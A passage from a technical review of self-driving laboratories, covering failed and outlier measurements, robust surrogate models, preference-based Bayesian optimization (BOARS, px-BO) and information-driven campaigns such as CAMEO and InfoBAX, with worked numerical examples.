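Two measurements then failed on mixtures with 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best result so far. They failed mainly because the backlight had shifted slightly relative to the droplet, which made it hard for the software to trace the droplet's outline. RAISE's error message was "contact angle measurement failed, retry experiment", but the program recorded 180 degrees both times, which penalized the most promising region.

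The agent found the mistake when it reviewed the results. With the operator's approval, it started a third campaign from the 18 valid readings and changed the rule so that the program would retry a failed measurement up to twice and then leave the score missing. The next five runs all succeeded, so the new rule remains untested. The best of them, with 34.6% ethanol, gave 68.1 degrees and was in the region that the false readings had penalized. The operator allowed one more experiment, and the agent chose 50% ethanol, which gave 67.8 degrees. The campaign ended 2.8 degrees from its target.

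The false readings clearly affected the search, but how much the repair improved the result is less clear. The team measured one mixture three times and got 73.6, 73.4 and 71.4 degrees, a spread of 2.2 degrees, so the smaller differences between 68.6, 68.1 and 67.8 could be noise. The agent concluded that these ingredients probably couldn't reach 65 degrees, but it based this on a single measurement at the ethanol limit, which it recommended repeating first.

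Nobody had told the agent about the backlight fault, so the fault still affected its choice of recipe after the repair. The agent chose a moderate amount of SDS for the final experiment partly to avoid the high-SDS mixtures where the measurements had failed. Access to the camera images might have prevented this.

### A real zero and a misleading 25%

A yield of zero can mean that the reaction made no product or that the instrument failed to detect it. The agent had to tell which had happened on RoboChem-Flex, a robot that runs reactions in a stream of liquid. The first valid run gave a yield of exactly zero, and the platform's software reported no problem with the analysis.

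The operator asked the agent to check the raw data. The product contains fluorine, so the platform used fluorine nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), in which different fluorine-containing molecules produce peaks at different positions. The product's peak should have appeared between −61 and −55 parts per million (ppm). The spectrum had a large peak at −76.5 ppm, but the highest signal in the product's range was less than 4% as tall and looked like noise. The saved settings showed that the instrument had made the intended measurement. The zero was therefore a real bad result, at least within the instrument's detection limit, and it belonged in the data.

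Checking the settings was worthwhile because an earlier attempt had nearly used the wrong measurement. The agent's program hadn't specified fluorine NMR, so the instrument defaulted to hydrogen. The run failed only because the requested acquisition time was incompatible with hydrogen mode. The agent then changed the time to a compatible one, and the wrong measurement would have run if the operator hadn't noticed. Every recipe would probably have scored zero, because the software would have searched for a fluorine peak in a hydrogen spectrum.

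The program was set to stop after five zeros in a row, which would have caught this kind of fault. But real zeros can also come in runs. In a human-directed campaign on the same reaction and platform, 27 of the 50 experiments gave no yield. If zeros that common came in random order, the chance of at least five in a row would be about 70%. Such a run is a good reason to look at the raw data, but it doesn't prove that the instrument is broken.

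A plausible reading can also be wrong. A later run gave a yield of 25%, but the platform's software marked the analysis as failed. The program kept the result out of the surrogate and paused the campaign, and the operator repeated the recipe. The repeat gave 48.5%, the highest yield in the campaign up to then. With only one repeat, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the measurement. But a program that accepted any yield between 0 and 100% would have accepted the 25% reading, making the best recipe so far look mediocre.

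### Filling failures with the worst value so far

If the recipe caused the failure, leaving the score missing discards useful information. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that the search may then keep proposing similar recipes. They describe a simple remedy called floor padding, which gives a failed run the worst valid score so far:

recorded score = measured score if the run succeeded, or the lowest valid score so far if it failed.

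If the valid yields so far are 35, 60 and 72%, for example, a failed run gets 35%, the lowest of them. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, and the value stays within the range of the real data, so it distorts the surrogate much less than an extreme value would.

Wakabayashi and colleagues tested floor padding on simulated problems with built-in failure regions, both alone and with a classifier that predicted which conditions would fail. Floor padding alone improved the score faster. Adding the classifier prevented more failures but made the search more cautious, which is a disadvantage when the best conditions are close to the failing ones.

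They then used floor padding in a real campaign to grow films of strontium ruthenate, a magnetic oxide. Some growth conditions produce the wrong material, so a failed run gives information about the recipe. In 35 runs, they made films with the highest electrical transport quality yet reported for this material under tensile strain.

Floor padding is reasonable when the recipe caused the failure and a failed sample is at least as bad as the worst successful one. It is wrong for a failed measurement, because the sample may be excellent. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend handling failed measurements separately, for example by measuring again or using another technique.

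The strength of the penalty also depends on which valid results happen to come first. If the first three valid yields are 78, 80 and 81%, a failed run is scored 78%, which does little to steer the search away from the conditions that failed. If one of those yields is 2%, the same failure is scored 2%. The software should also lower earlier padded scores when a worse valid result arrives, since otherwise a failed run could rank above a successful one. If the first run fails, the software has no score to copy and has to wait for a success.

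### Surrogates that discount outliers

Some faulty readings come without an error message. An ordinary Gaussian process assumes normally distributed noise, under which very large errors are practically impossible, so it shifts its prediction towards an outlier.

Suppose a reaction yields 70% at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 °C, but a fault changes the reading at 80 °C to 95%. The surrogate models the true yield as varying around a baseline of 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9 between yields 10 °C apart. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows the yields predicted by an ordinary surrogate and three robust ones.

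| Surrogate | At 80 °C | At 70 and 90 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 82.3% | 77.8% |
| Student-t noise | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Robust conjugate Gaussian process | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Relevance pursuit | 70.2% | 70.1% |

The ordinary surrogate predicts almost 78% at 70 and 90 °C, although both readings there were 70%. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, so doubling the error in a reading would double the shift in the prediction. Letting the software re-estimate the noise may not help much, because one outlier can make all the readings look unreliable.

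**Student-t noise** replaces the normal distribution with one that has thicker tails, so large errors are rare but possible. A reading's weight, relative to its weight under normal noise, is

weight = (ν + 1) / (ν + r²/s²),

where r is its distance from the fitted curve and s is the typical size of the noise. The number ν sets the thickness of the tails, with smaller values making them thicker. With ν = 4 and s = 2, the faulty reading has about 3% of its normal weight. The drawback is that the predictions no longer have an exact formula, so the software has to approximate them.

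**Robust conjugate Gaussian processes** keep an exact formula. They increase the noise variance of readings that are far from the surrogate's baseline:

noise variance = σ² · (1 + (y − m)²/c²).

Here y is the reading, m is the baseline, σ² is the usual noise variance, and c sets how quickly a reading's weight falls with distance from the baseline. The method also makes a small correction to the reading. With c = 4, the variance of the faulty reading rises from 4 to 160. Because this form of the method weights readings by their distance from the baseline, it can also discount a good result that neighbouring readings support.

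**Relevance pursuit** compares each reading with the prediction from all the others. It starts with no extra noise variance for any reading, then adds some to one reading at a time, choosing the reading that most improves the fit. It then uses a statistical comparison to determine how many readings to treat as outliers. In the example, the other four readings predict 70% at 80 °C with a variance of 7.9, including noise. The best extra variance for the faulty reading is the squared error minus this variance, 25² − 7.9 = 617. The method also lists suspicious readings for the scientists to check.

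### When the outlier is a discovery

A real, narrow peak of 95% at 80 °C would produce the same five readings, and all three robust methods would then hide the best result of the campaign. The obvious step is to make a fresh sample at 80 °C and measure it, since more data can show whether the reading was a fault or a discovery.

The surrogate may still discount a surprising reading after a repeat has confirmed it. Suppose the fresh sample yields 94%. If the other assumptions stay the same, the Student-t prediction rises only to 71.4%, because two large errors fit the model better than a yield that changes so quickly with temperature. An ordinary Gaussian process would predict 86.2%. After a successful repeat, the designer should therefore restore the normal weight of both readings and let the software re-estimate the length scale.

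False low readings are often more damaging than false high ones. The search usually exposes a one-off high reading by sampling nearby, but it avoids the area around a low one, so the low reading may never be checked. If the fault in the example had produced a yield of 0%, the ordinary surrogate would predict about 35% at 80 °C and 48% at 70 and 90 °C. Robust surrogates limit the damage without requiring a repeat of every poor result.

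### A second model that excludes regions

Robust surrogates discount individual readings. Dual-GP, a method from Harris and colleagues, instead excludes whole regions where the data are likely to be poor. Its main surrogate predicts the score as usual, and a second identifies those regions by predicting the quality of the raw spectrum.

The team's first test used simulated spectra with a single peak whose height depended on one setting, x, between 0 and 1. The spectra were much noisier when x was above 0.7. The software measured quality by comparing each spectrum with a clean reference using a structural similarity index. Wherever the second surrogate predicted a similarity below 0.3, the software set the acquisition function to zero, so the search could not measure there. After 50 steps, the ordinary search had taken many measurements in the noisy region, while Dual-GP had mostly avoided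 it and estimated the curve's parameters faster.

In the second test, the spectra had random distortions when x was between 0.3 and 0.6. A person reviewed the spectra in groups of nine and scored each from 1 to 10, and the search excluded regions with a predicted score of 3 or less. The second surrogate placed the distorted region between 0.3 and 0.59.

The third test used data from an earlier campaign that grew tungsten diselenide films with a laser. The team ranked 108 spectra by quality and simulated a search over 50,625 combinations of four growth settings. Dual-GP mapped the score most accurately, followed by random sampling. An ordinary surrogate that always chose the most uncertain point did worst because it spent many of its 200 steps at the edges of the search space.

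These results are promising, but none came from a live campaign. In the film test, the "true" map was itself a surrogate fitted to the earlier experiments, so the test can't show how well the method would map the real material. Choosing the most uncertain point was also a weak baseline, because even random sampling beat it. The aim in all three tests was to learn the shape of the response, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly Dual-GP would find the best sample.

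The main risk is that a new phenomenon can look like bad data. Harris and colleagues list new physics, noise and outliers among the reasons a scalarizer can fail. Any of these can make a spectrum less similar to the reference. If the second surrogate excludes a region because of one unfamiliar spectrum, the search collects no more data there, so it can't correct the mistake.

Human scoring reduces this risk, since a scientist can give a strange but interesting spectrum a high score. Taking the second surrogate's uncertainty into account also helps. If the surrogate predicts a similarity of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is a 40% chance that the true value is above 0.3, and that chance is too high to exclude the region. The designer can also reserve a few experiments for excluded regions and have someone look at the spectra.

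### SmartDope's 158% quantum yield

A simpler check rejects any reading outside a fixed range. A limit of 100% makes sense for chemical yield, because a reaction can't turn more than all of its starting material into product. Quantum yield is also usually expressed as a percentage, so a designer might give it the same limit.

Rejecting quantum yields above 100% would have been a mistake for SmartDope, the self-driving laboratory for doped quantum dots. Nanowerk's *Autonomous lab reduces discovery of best-in-class quantum dots from years to hours* reports that SmartDope found a recipe with a yield of 158% within a day. The previous record for this class of dots was 130%. If the software had also replaced rejected readings with a penalty, it would have steered the search away from its best recipe.

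A quantum yield can exceed 100% because some materials can turn one high-energy photon into two lower-energy ones, a process called quantum cutting. For example, a 365-nanometre ultraviolet photon has about 2.7 times the energy of a 980-nanometre infrared photon, so a quantum yield of 158% at those wavelengths would return only 59% of the absorbed energy as light. If each absorbed photon can produce at most two others, the correct limit on the quantum yield is 200%.

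But 158% could also come from the kind of absorption error described earlier for dilute samples. An ordinary dot with a true yield of 90% would give the same figure if the instrument detected only 57% of the light the dot absorbed. Nanowerk's report, a university press release, gives no uncertainty for the record.

A designer should therefore automatically reject only readings that break a physical law, after checking that the law applies to the material. A merely surprising reading should stay out of the surrogate until someone has repeated it, preferably at a different concentration or on another instrument. Past results are a poor basis for rejection, because a limit set 10% above the old record, at 143%, would still have excluded SmartDope's result.

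Clipping, which changes an implausible reading to the nearest allowed value, has the same drawbacks as the ceiling on a desirability function. The agent's program on RoboChem-Flex clipped reaction yields to between 0 and 100%, so it would have recorded a faulty reading of 130% as a 100% yield.

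## Learning the objective from experimenters' judgements

Scientists can often tell which of two spectra is better without being able to write a formula that ranks them. Trade-offs are similarly hard to quantify. A display engineer may prefer green emitter A to B on sight, but have no idea how much area a nanometre of linewidth is worth. Software can infer the objective from experimenters' choices between results, so they don't have to specify weights.

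An autonomous experiment could also ask the experimenter to mark each sample out of ten, but a person's scale tends to drift. A film that earned a 7 in the first hour may look like a 5 after several better ones. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) gives this drift as one reason to prefer comparisons between samples. But each comparison carries less information than a mark, so the experimenter has to answer more questions.

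### From choices to a utility

The usual model assumes that each result has a hidden utility, g, and that the person perceives it with some random error. The chance of preferring A to B then depends on the difference in utility:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((g_A − g_B) / (√2 · λ)),

where λ is the standard deviation of the error in judging one result. If λ is 0.5 and A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the person picks A 92% of the time. If the difference is only 0.2, the figure drops to 61%.

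The software infers the utilities from the answers. Suppose it starts with no information about A and B, and gives each utility a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the engineer then prefers A, with λ still at 0.5, A's expected utility rises to 0.50 and B's falls to −0.50. The predicted chance of the same answer again rises from 50% to 80%. The answer also affects the expected utilities of results that nobody has judged. If the kernel gives another spectrum's utility a correlation of 0.8 with A's and none with B's, that spectrum's expected utility rises to 0.40.

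One answer reduces the standard deviation of A's utility only to 0.86, whereas a numerical reading with an error of 0.5 would have reduced it to 0.45. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) explains that searches based on comparisons need different acquisition functions because the uncertainty stays high even at points the person has already compared. The problem gets worse as the number of settings grows. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods perform poorly beyond low and medium numbers of settings, and proposes searching locally instead.

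Utilities also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to all of them wouldn't change the predicted choices, so comparisons can rank the samples but can't show whether the best one is good enough to use.

### Alternating questions with experiments

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, learn the utility as a function of the measured outcomes instead of the settings. For the green emitters, the outcomes would be area, linewidth and wavelength. The method alternates between experiments and questions:

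1. The laboratory runs a first batch, and the software fits surrogates that predict the outcomes from the settings.
2. The software shows the person pairs of outcomes and fits a second model, of utility, to the choices.
3. It picks the next batch by expected improvement in utility, averaged over the uncertainty in both models.
4. After the last batch, the person chooses a favourite from the measured results.

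The pairs can include outcomes that the surrogates predict but no experiment has produced, so the person can answer without waiting for new samples. The learned utility can also take any shape. It could peak at a medium stiffness, for example, without anyone choosing the target and limits that a desirability function needs.

To choose a question, the software looks for the pair with the highest expected utility of the better option:

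EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max(g(y₁), g(y₂))].

Suppose both outcomes in one pair are known to have a utility of 1, while the utilities in another pair are independent, each with an expected value of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The first pair scores 1 and the second scores 1.36, so the software asks about the second. Lin and colleagues proved that when the person makes no errors, this rule finds the question with the greatest expected benefit for the final choice.

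The software considers only outcomes that the surrogates predict are achievable. Otherwise it could waste questions on a very bright emitter with a 5-nanometre linewidth that no recipe can make. In the team's tests, questions drawn from a wide range of imaginable outcomes worked less well.

Those tests were all simulations, including two car-design problems. The simulated people answered 75 questions and chose the worse option 10% of the time. The method found better designs than a multi-objective search, and only a search that knew the true utility did better. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch worked about as well as spreading them over three rounds, so a scientist might need only one session. However, the simulated people never got tired or changed their minds.

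The person can also judge only what the software displays. Someone who sees only peak position and linewidth, for example, can't object to a broad second emission band.

### Voting on spectra with BOARS

The Bayesian optimized active recommender system (BOARS) shows the operator the whole spectrum. Biswas, Liu and colleagues built it at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for operators who want to see some data before deciding what to look for, and describe it in *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system* (2023).

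The operator votes on each spectrum as it arrives: 0 for bad, 1 for good and 2 for very good. The first spectrum with a positive vote becomes the target. For each later one, the operator also chooses a number p between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to add:

new target = ((1 − p) · V · old target + p · v · spectrum) / ((1 − p) · V + p · v),

where v is the new vote and V is the sum of the earlier votes. Suppose the first spectrum got a 1 and the second gets a 2. With p at 0.5, the second makes up two-thirds of the new target, and with p at 0.2 it makes up one-third. Setting p to 1 discards the old target altogether.

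During voting, a spectrum's score is its structural similarity to the target plus a bonus proportional to its vote. Once the operator is satisfied with the target, the software drops the bonus, recalculates the earlier scores from the saved spectra and continues autonomously. The operator can't resume voting after that.

Biswas and colleagues tried BOARS on two 200-nanometre-thick films of lead titanate, a ferroelectric. The spectra were hysteresis loops, which show how the film responds as a voltage rises and falls. The operator voted for loops that looked symmetrical. The surrogate predicted the score at each location from a 4-by-4-pixel patch of the surface image.

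The first tests used loops that the team had already measured at all 2,500 points of a grid on each film. The operator voted on ten loops, and the software then selected 200 more. An ordinary Gaussian process tended to reproduce the pattern in the surface image, even where that pattern had little to do with the loops. The team added a neural network that reduced each patch to two numbers before passing them to the Gaussian process. This barely changed the mean squared error on the first film (0.059 to 0.058) but cut it from 0.066 to 0.050 on the second.

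Next, they ran BOARS live on an atomic force microscope with the second film. It measured 110 of 16,384 possible points in under 30 minutes; measuring them all would have taken 15 to 24 hours. The operator voted differently this time, though still for symmetrical loops, and the resulting map showed similar trends. The loops' symmetry was only weakly related to the pattern on the surface. The team suggest that it depends more on defects below the surface, which this kind of microscopy can't image.

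These tests show that the search can find spectra similar to a target. They provide little evidence about whether the votes produced the right target, because the team defined the "ground truth" as similarity to that same target. The live run was also fairly easy, since nearly the whole area scored highly on the map.

Averaging the votes can create a target that the operator would reject. If the operator votes equally for narrow emission peaks at 512 and 528 nanometres, the average is a single broad peak at 520, as in the earlier example of two mixed emitters. The software would then look for a broad peak, although the operator had approved only narrow ones.

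### Laboratory uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent uses in physical laboratories are hard to find. The closest is px-BO. *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* (Biswas, Funakubo and Liu, 2026) develops this method partly because BOARS limits human input to the early stage of a campaign. The operator compares each new spectrum with the best so far and with a few earlier ones picked at random, rather than averaging spectra into a target. A Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the choice formula above, converts these comparisons into utilities.

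Comparing every pair among 100 spectra would take 4,950 votes. Five votes per new spectrum would reduce this to about 500, which is still a lot of work. The software therefore generates some of the votes. It finds the earlier sample most similar to the new one and predicts how that sample would fare in each comparison. The operator occasionally reviews these votes and reverses any that are wrong.

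The team tested px-BO on simulated data and on measurements from a lead titanate film. They report that the software's votes were highly accurate for familiar patterns, but that it needed people to steer it towards new ones. This is the main risk of the shortcut, because the software gives an unfamiliar spectrum the same votes as the old spectrum it most resembles until the operator's next review.

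*Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) used experts' rankings of candidate drugs for EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target. In preliminary tests, its model predicted about 80% of the preferences correctly from properties such as binding affinity and half-life. This accuracy doesn't show whether the preferred molecules work. The preference pairs also came from rankings, so one person's preferences couldn't contradict each other, as they could if that person had compared each pair separately.

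### Inconsistent judges and first impressions

Some of the most detailed evidence on human judges comes from computer graphics. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) gave two professional 3D artists a tool for simplifying complex models while preserving their appearance. In each round, the artists rated four versions from 1 to 5, or gave a 0 to skip a faulty one. The software converted the ratings into pairwise preferences and generated four more versions.

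Over three months, only 16 of the 134 searches that went beyond the first round ended with a satisfactory model. The artists stopped another 415 searches after one round, so these 134 may have been the harder cases. In a follow-up study with 20 people, 97 of 200 searches succeeded. Of the 79 searches that ran long enough to analyse, only four showed a significant rise in average ratings.

The study can't separate the effect of poor judgements from that of a weak algorithm. But one artist gave two identical models a 4 and a 1 in the same round, which can only be a judging error. He said his ratings depended strongly on what he had seen before, and that he tended to give one model in each round a terrible rating. He had also sometimes changed his goal partway through. After many rounds, the other artist was frustrated to see flawed versions when he had already seen a fairly good one.

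First impressions could matter even more in a system like BOARS, where the operator may choose the target after seeing ten randomly chosen spectra. If 5% of the locations on a sample give the most interesting kind of spectrum, there is a 60% chance that none of the first ten will be of that kind. The operator would then choose the best of the ordinary spectra, and the software would search for similar ones for the rest of the campaign.

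### Learning what pleases the judge

The artists also gave top marks to a simplified wheel with faulty geometry on the back. The tool displayed it from the front, and the artist who discussed it afterwards said he hadn't noticed the flaw. Ratings don't penalize damage the artists can't see, so nothing steers the optimizer away from versions with damage on the far side.

In a laboratory, the equivalent might be a preference for clean-looking data. There seems to be little direct evidence of how strongly scientists hold this preference, but an optimizer could exploit it. If most of the noise comes from photon counting, quadrupling the exposure halves the relative noise. An optimizer that controls the exposure could therefore gain votes by measuring for longer without improving the sample. Dual-GP also uses human scores of data quality, but keeps them out of the main score.

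The error term in the choice model doesn't correct for this kind of bias. Suppose one sample's true utility is 0.5 higher than another's, but its spectrum is noisier, and the judge unconsciously adds 1 to the utility of the sample with the smoother spectrum. With λ at 0.5, the judge picks the better sample only 24% of the time. Asking the question 100 times would raise the probability the software assigns to the wrong ranking.

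### Repeated questions, ties and independent measurements

Repeating a comparison helps with random errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 90% of the time. It is best to separate the repeats and swap the positions of the two results so that the judge doesn't recognize the pair.

A few repeats also show how reliable the judge is. Someone who makes independent errors on 10% of answers will answer a repeated pair the same way 82% of the time. If agreement is much lower, the designer should increase λ or find out what makes the choice difficult. In their graphics study, Ou and colleagues suggest occasionally showing earlier results again to check consistency, and keeping saved results visible for comparison with new ones. They didn't test either suggestion.

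Judges should also be able to say they can't decide. Ou and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of collecting opinions on text summaries and photo colours, using data from 360 people. All six offered an "I don't know" option. People who had to rank the results without ties used it more often than people who could mark ties and show how far apart the results were. Without ties or an "I don't know" option, some of those answers would probably have been guesses.

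The team recommend rankings with ties and gaps. They say this format gave the highest learned utility in both tasks, but simple pairwise choices scored higher in their own table for the text task. The case for rankings is stronger on efficiency, because ranking four results gives six comparisons and took about the same time per result as comparing pairs. However, one badly misplaced result can reverse three of those comparisons.

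Collecting ties is useful only if the model can handle them. The optimizers in that study discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers. But a tie suggests that the two utilities are close, and "I don't know" may mean that the display leaves out something the judge needs to see.

Detecting a shared bias requires evidence that doesn't come from the judge. The simplest precaution is to fix the exposure and other display conditions so that they can't influence the vote. The laboratory can also take samples with high, middling and low learned utility and measure a relevant property that the judge never sees. For emitters chosen by their spectra, this could be the quantum yield. If the quantum yield doesn't rise with the utility, the optimizer has probably learned the judge's taste in spectra.

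## Campaigns that aim at knowledge instead of a best sample

The objectives described so far, including those learned from people's choices, all rank samples. But some scientists may want to know where a material changes from one crystal structure to another, or which of two mechanisms limits a reaction, rather than which sample is best.

### Two aims on one line of compositions

Suppose a laboratory can mix metals A and B in any proportion. The alloy is hardest at 25% B, and its crystal structure changes at 62% B. A campaign that maximizes hardness tests 0, 50, 75 and 100% B and then makes eight more alloys between 20 and 30%. It finds the hardest alloy, but shows only that the structure changes somewhere between 50 and 75%.

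A campaign to find the boundary can test the two ends, then keep testing the midpoint of the interval that contains the change. With the same 12 experiments, it locates the boundary to within 0.1% of the range. But after the first midpoint it makes no alloys below 50% B, so it never comes near the hardest one. This search also works reliably only if there is a single boundary and every reading is correct. A more general rule has to allow for unreliable results.

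### Expected information gain

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the p are the probabilities of the possible answers. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of zero. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the average drop in entropy that its result y would bring:

EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E[H[p(θ | y)]],

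where θ is the answer to the question. In the midpoint search, every experiment halves the possible range and so gains 1 bit.

Suppose two equally likely hypotheses put the boundary at 40% B and 60% B, respectively. The laboratory can test an alloy at 50% or one at 55%. The hypotheses predict different structures at both compositions, but the 55% alloy gives a weaker diffraction pattern, so the software is less likely to identify its structure correctly.

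| Candidate | Correct readings | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% B | 90% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 55% B | 60% | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

After one reading at 50% B, the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 90%, which leaves an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. The laboratory would need at least 19 independent readings at 55% B to expect as much information as from one reading at 50% B.

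The same quantity can also be written in terms of the result:

EIG(x) = H[p(y)] − E[H[p(y | θ)]].

The first term is the uncertainty about the result, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the answer were already known. Before the experiment, the two structures are equally likely to be reported at each composition, so the first term is 1 bit for both experiments. A rule that favoured only unpredictable results would rate the two experiments equally.

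### Four questions and four places to measure

The software can calculate information gain only for a stated question, and different questions lead to different experiments.

| Question | What is uncertain | Where to measure next |
|---|---|---|
| What is the property at every setting? | The whole response | Where the surrogate is least certain |
| What is the value of a constant in a known law? | The model's parameters | Where the result depends most on the constant |
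| Which explanation is right? | The choice between hypotheses | Where the explanations predict different results |
| Which settings meet a specification? | Membership of a subset | Where a measurement would settle which samples pass |

The first rule, uncertainty sampling, spreads experiments over the whole search space, while the second can concentrate them at one setting. If a compound decays as e^(−kt) and the measurement noise is constant, the most informative time for estimating k is t = 1/k, when 37% of the compound remains. Much earlier or later readings hardly depend on k. The designer needs a rough value of k to choose that time, so the software usually updates that value as results arrive.

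Choosing between explanations is an old aim of laboratory automation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes by choosing experiments to distinguish between rival hypotheses. Its successor, Eve, to which the survey traces today's self-driving laboratories, emphasized optimization more. Microscopists have since returned to the earlier aim. Kalinin cites an autonomous experiment on barium titanate that compared physical models and found that domain-wall motion controlled the growth of ferroelectric domains.

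Xu and colleagues' review of embodied AI gives a condition under which two mechanisms would produce the same records in any experiment the laboratory could run. The information gain about which mechanism is correct is then zero at every setting, so the laboratory needs a different instrument rather than a better search.

### CAMEO

Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On-the-fly Closed-loop Autonomous Materials Discovery via Bayesian Active Learning*, used a system named CAMEO to pursue both knowledge and a best sample. They studied alloys of germanium, antimony and tellurium, which can store data by switching between a glassy and a crystalline state. They sought the alloy with the largest difference in optical band gap between the two states, because a larger difference gives more optical contrast.

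One wafer already carried 177 compositions, so CAMEO only had to choose which to study next. In each round, it used a synchrotron's X-ray beam to measure the crystal structure while a person calculated the band-gap difference from optical data. The campaign had two stages:

1. CAMEO chose the composition that it predicted would remove the most errors from the phase map, which shows the structures that form at each composition.
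2. Once the map had reached 80% convergence, it fitted a separate surrogate to each phase region and searched the most promising one for the highest value of μ + βσ + γd.

Here μ and σ are the surrogate's prediction and standard deviation, β sets how much to explore, d is the distance to the nearest phase boundary, and γ sets whether to favour the middle or the edge of the region.

CAMEO found the best composition, Ge₄Sb₆Te₇, in 19 rounds that took about 10 hours. Measuring all 177 compositions would have taken over 90 hours. The band-gap difference was 0.76 electronvolts, compared with 0.23 for Ge₂Sb₂Te₅, a standard material. This composition lay on a phase boundary and contained tiny regions of a second phase, which the team think increased the difference. A test device survived at least 30,000 switching cycles.

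The team then measured the remaining compositions and replayed the search 100 times. CAMEO's average lead over a standard Bayesian search peaked at about 20 experiments according to the main text, or 30 according to the methods section. Part of this lead may come from extra data, because CAMEO used raw optical spectra from the whole wafer to judge which compositions were similar before the first X-ray measurement. The band gaps come from those same spectra. The standard search used composition and the calculated band-gap differences, so the comparison doesn't show how much mapping first would help without the spectra.

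### Bayesian algorithm execution

Many practical problems call for every recipe that meets certain criteria, not a full map or a single optimum. For example, a catalyst maker may want every recipe that gives uniform particles of certain sizes. A long list is useful because some candidates will later fail for reasons the campaign didn't measure, such as toxicity or slow degradation.

Chitturi, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted materials discovery using Bayesian algorithm execution*, let the user state such a goal as a short program. The program is a filter that would return the right settings if the properties were known everywhere. Since they aren't, the team's InfoBAX method runs the filter on guesses:

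1. Draw random functions from the surrogates, each consistent with the data so far.
2. Run the filter on each function as if it were the truth, which gives a set of target settings and their predicted properties.
3. Temporarily add each set to the data and calculate how much it would reduce the uncertainty at every candidate.
4. Measure the candidate with the largest average reduction and discard the temporary data.

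For one property, the score is

InfoBAX(x) = H[p(y | D)] − (1/n) Σ H[p(y | D ∪ Tᵢ)],

where D is the measured data and Tᵢ is the target set from the i-th of n random functions. This has the same form as the second formula for information gain, with the filter's output as the answer.

Suppose the predicted results at two candidates have standard deviations of 8 and 4, and adding the temporary targets reduces them to 7.8 and 2. For normal distributions, the gain is log₂(before / after), so it is 0.04 bits for the first candidate and 1 bit for the second. Uncertainty sampling would measure the first, although the result would provide almost no information about the goal.

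A simpler version, MeanBAX, runs the filter once on the surrogates' mean predictions and measures the most uncertain setting in the resulting set. A third version, SwitchBAX, uses MeanBAX until that set is empty or fully measured, then switches to InfoBAX.

Chitturi and colleagues tested all three methods on existing data. One task was to find recipes for titanium dioxide particles with a radius within 0.5 nanometres of any of six values and a size spread below 5%. The three methods found more of the qualifying recipes than random sampling, uncertainty sampling or a hypervolume search. The hypervolume search missed large, uniform particles because they weren't among the trade-offs it looked for. Uncertainty sampling was about as good as the three methods at predicting which recipes would qualify, probably because the data came from a smooth fitted model that was easy to learn everywhere.

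The second data set contained real measurements of 921 iron-cobalt-nickel alloys. For a target consisting of four separate combinations of magnetic properties, the new methods also predicted the qualifying alloys much better than uncertainty sampling. MeanBAX did best early on and InfoBAX did best in longer campaigns, while SwitchBAX performed well in both. These tests were all retrospective, but they are good evidence that the search strategy should match what the experiment is meant to find out. The methods still depend on the user's filter, and if it is based on a poor figure of merit, they will identify the wrong materials even when their predictions are accurate.

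### Brookhaven's scientific value agent

A visitor to a synchrotron may be unable to write even a filter. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, suggest a default for such cases, based on how staff and users at Brookhaven National Laboratory choose measurements. They assume that measurements are most valuable where the data change quickly. The value of measurement i is

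U_i = Σ_j g(y_i, y_j) · exp(−½ · h(x_i, x_j)² / h_min²),

where g is the distance between two spectra, h is the distance between their settings, and h_min is the distance from x_i to its nearest measured neighbour. A measurement scores highly if its spectrum differs from those taken at nearby settings.

Suppose a material changes structure between 20 and 25 °C, spectra of the same structure are identical, and spectra of different structures are 10 units apart. The laboratory measures at 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C, and then at 25 °C.

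| Temperature (°C) | Structure | Value after four measurements | Value after the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 20 | First | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 25 | Second | – | 6.2 |
| 30 | Second | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 40 | Second | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first four values suggest that the boundary lies between 20 and 30 °C. After the fifth measurement, the value at 30 °C drops because the nearest measured temperature now has the same spectrum. The two highest values are then on either side of the true boundary. The software fits a Gaussian process to these values and uses an ordinary acquisition function to choose the next temperature. It has to recalculate every value after each measurement.

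In simulations with sharp phase boundaries, the agent reconstructed the map with about a tenth of the error of an evenly spaced grid. On data from barium titanate, whose transitions look gradual in this kind of measurement, it did no better than the grid. A neural network trained to recognize the phases helped the agent concentrate its measurements on the transitions, but the grid still reconstructed the phase fractions at least as well.

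Carbone and colleagues' default is sensible for a facility that receives many kinds of sample, but it still reflects a judgement about what matters. Their standard choice of g is the Euclidean distance, which also responds to changes in sample thickness or lamp power. A large region of uniform structure would get a low value even if it had an unusually useful property.

### Noise and artefacts that look informative

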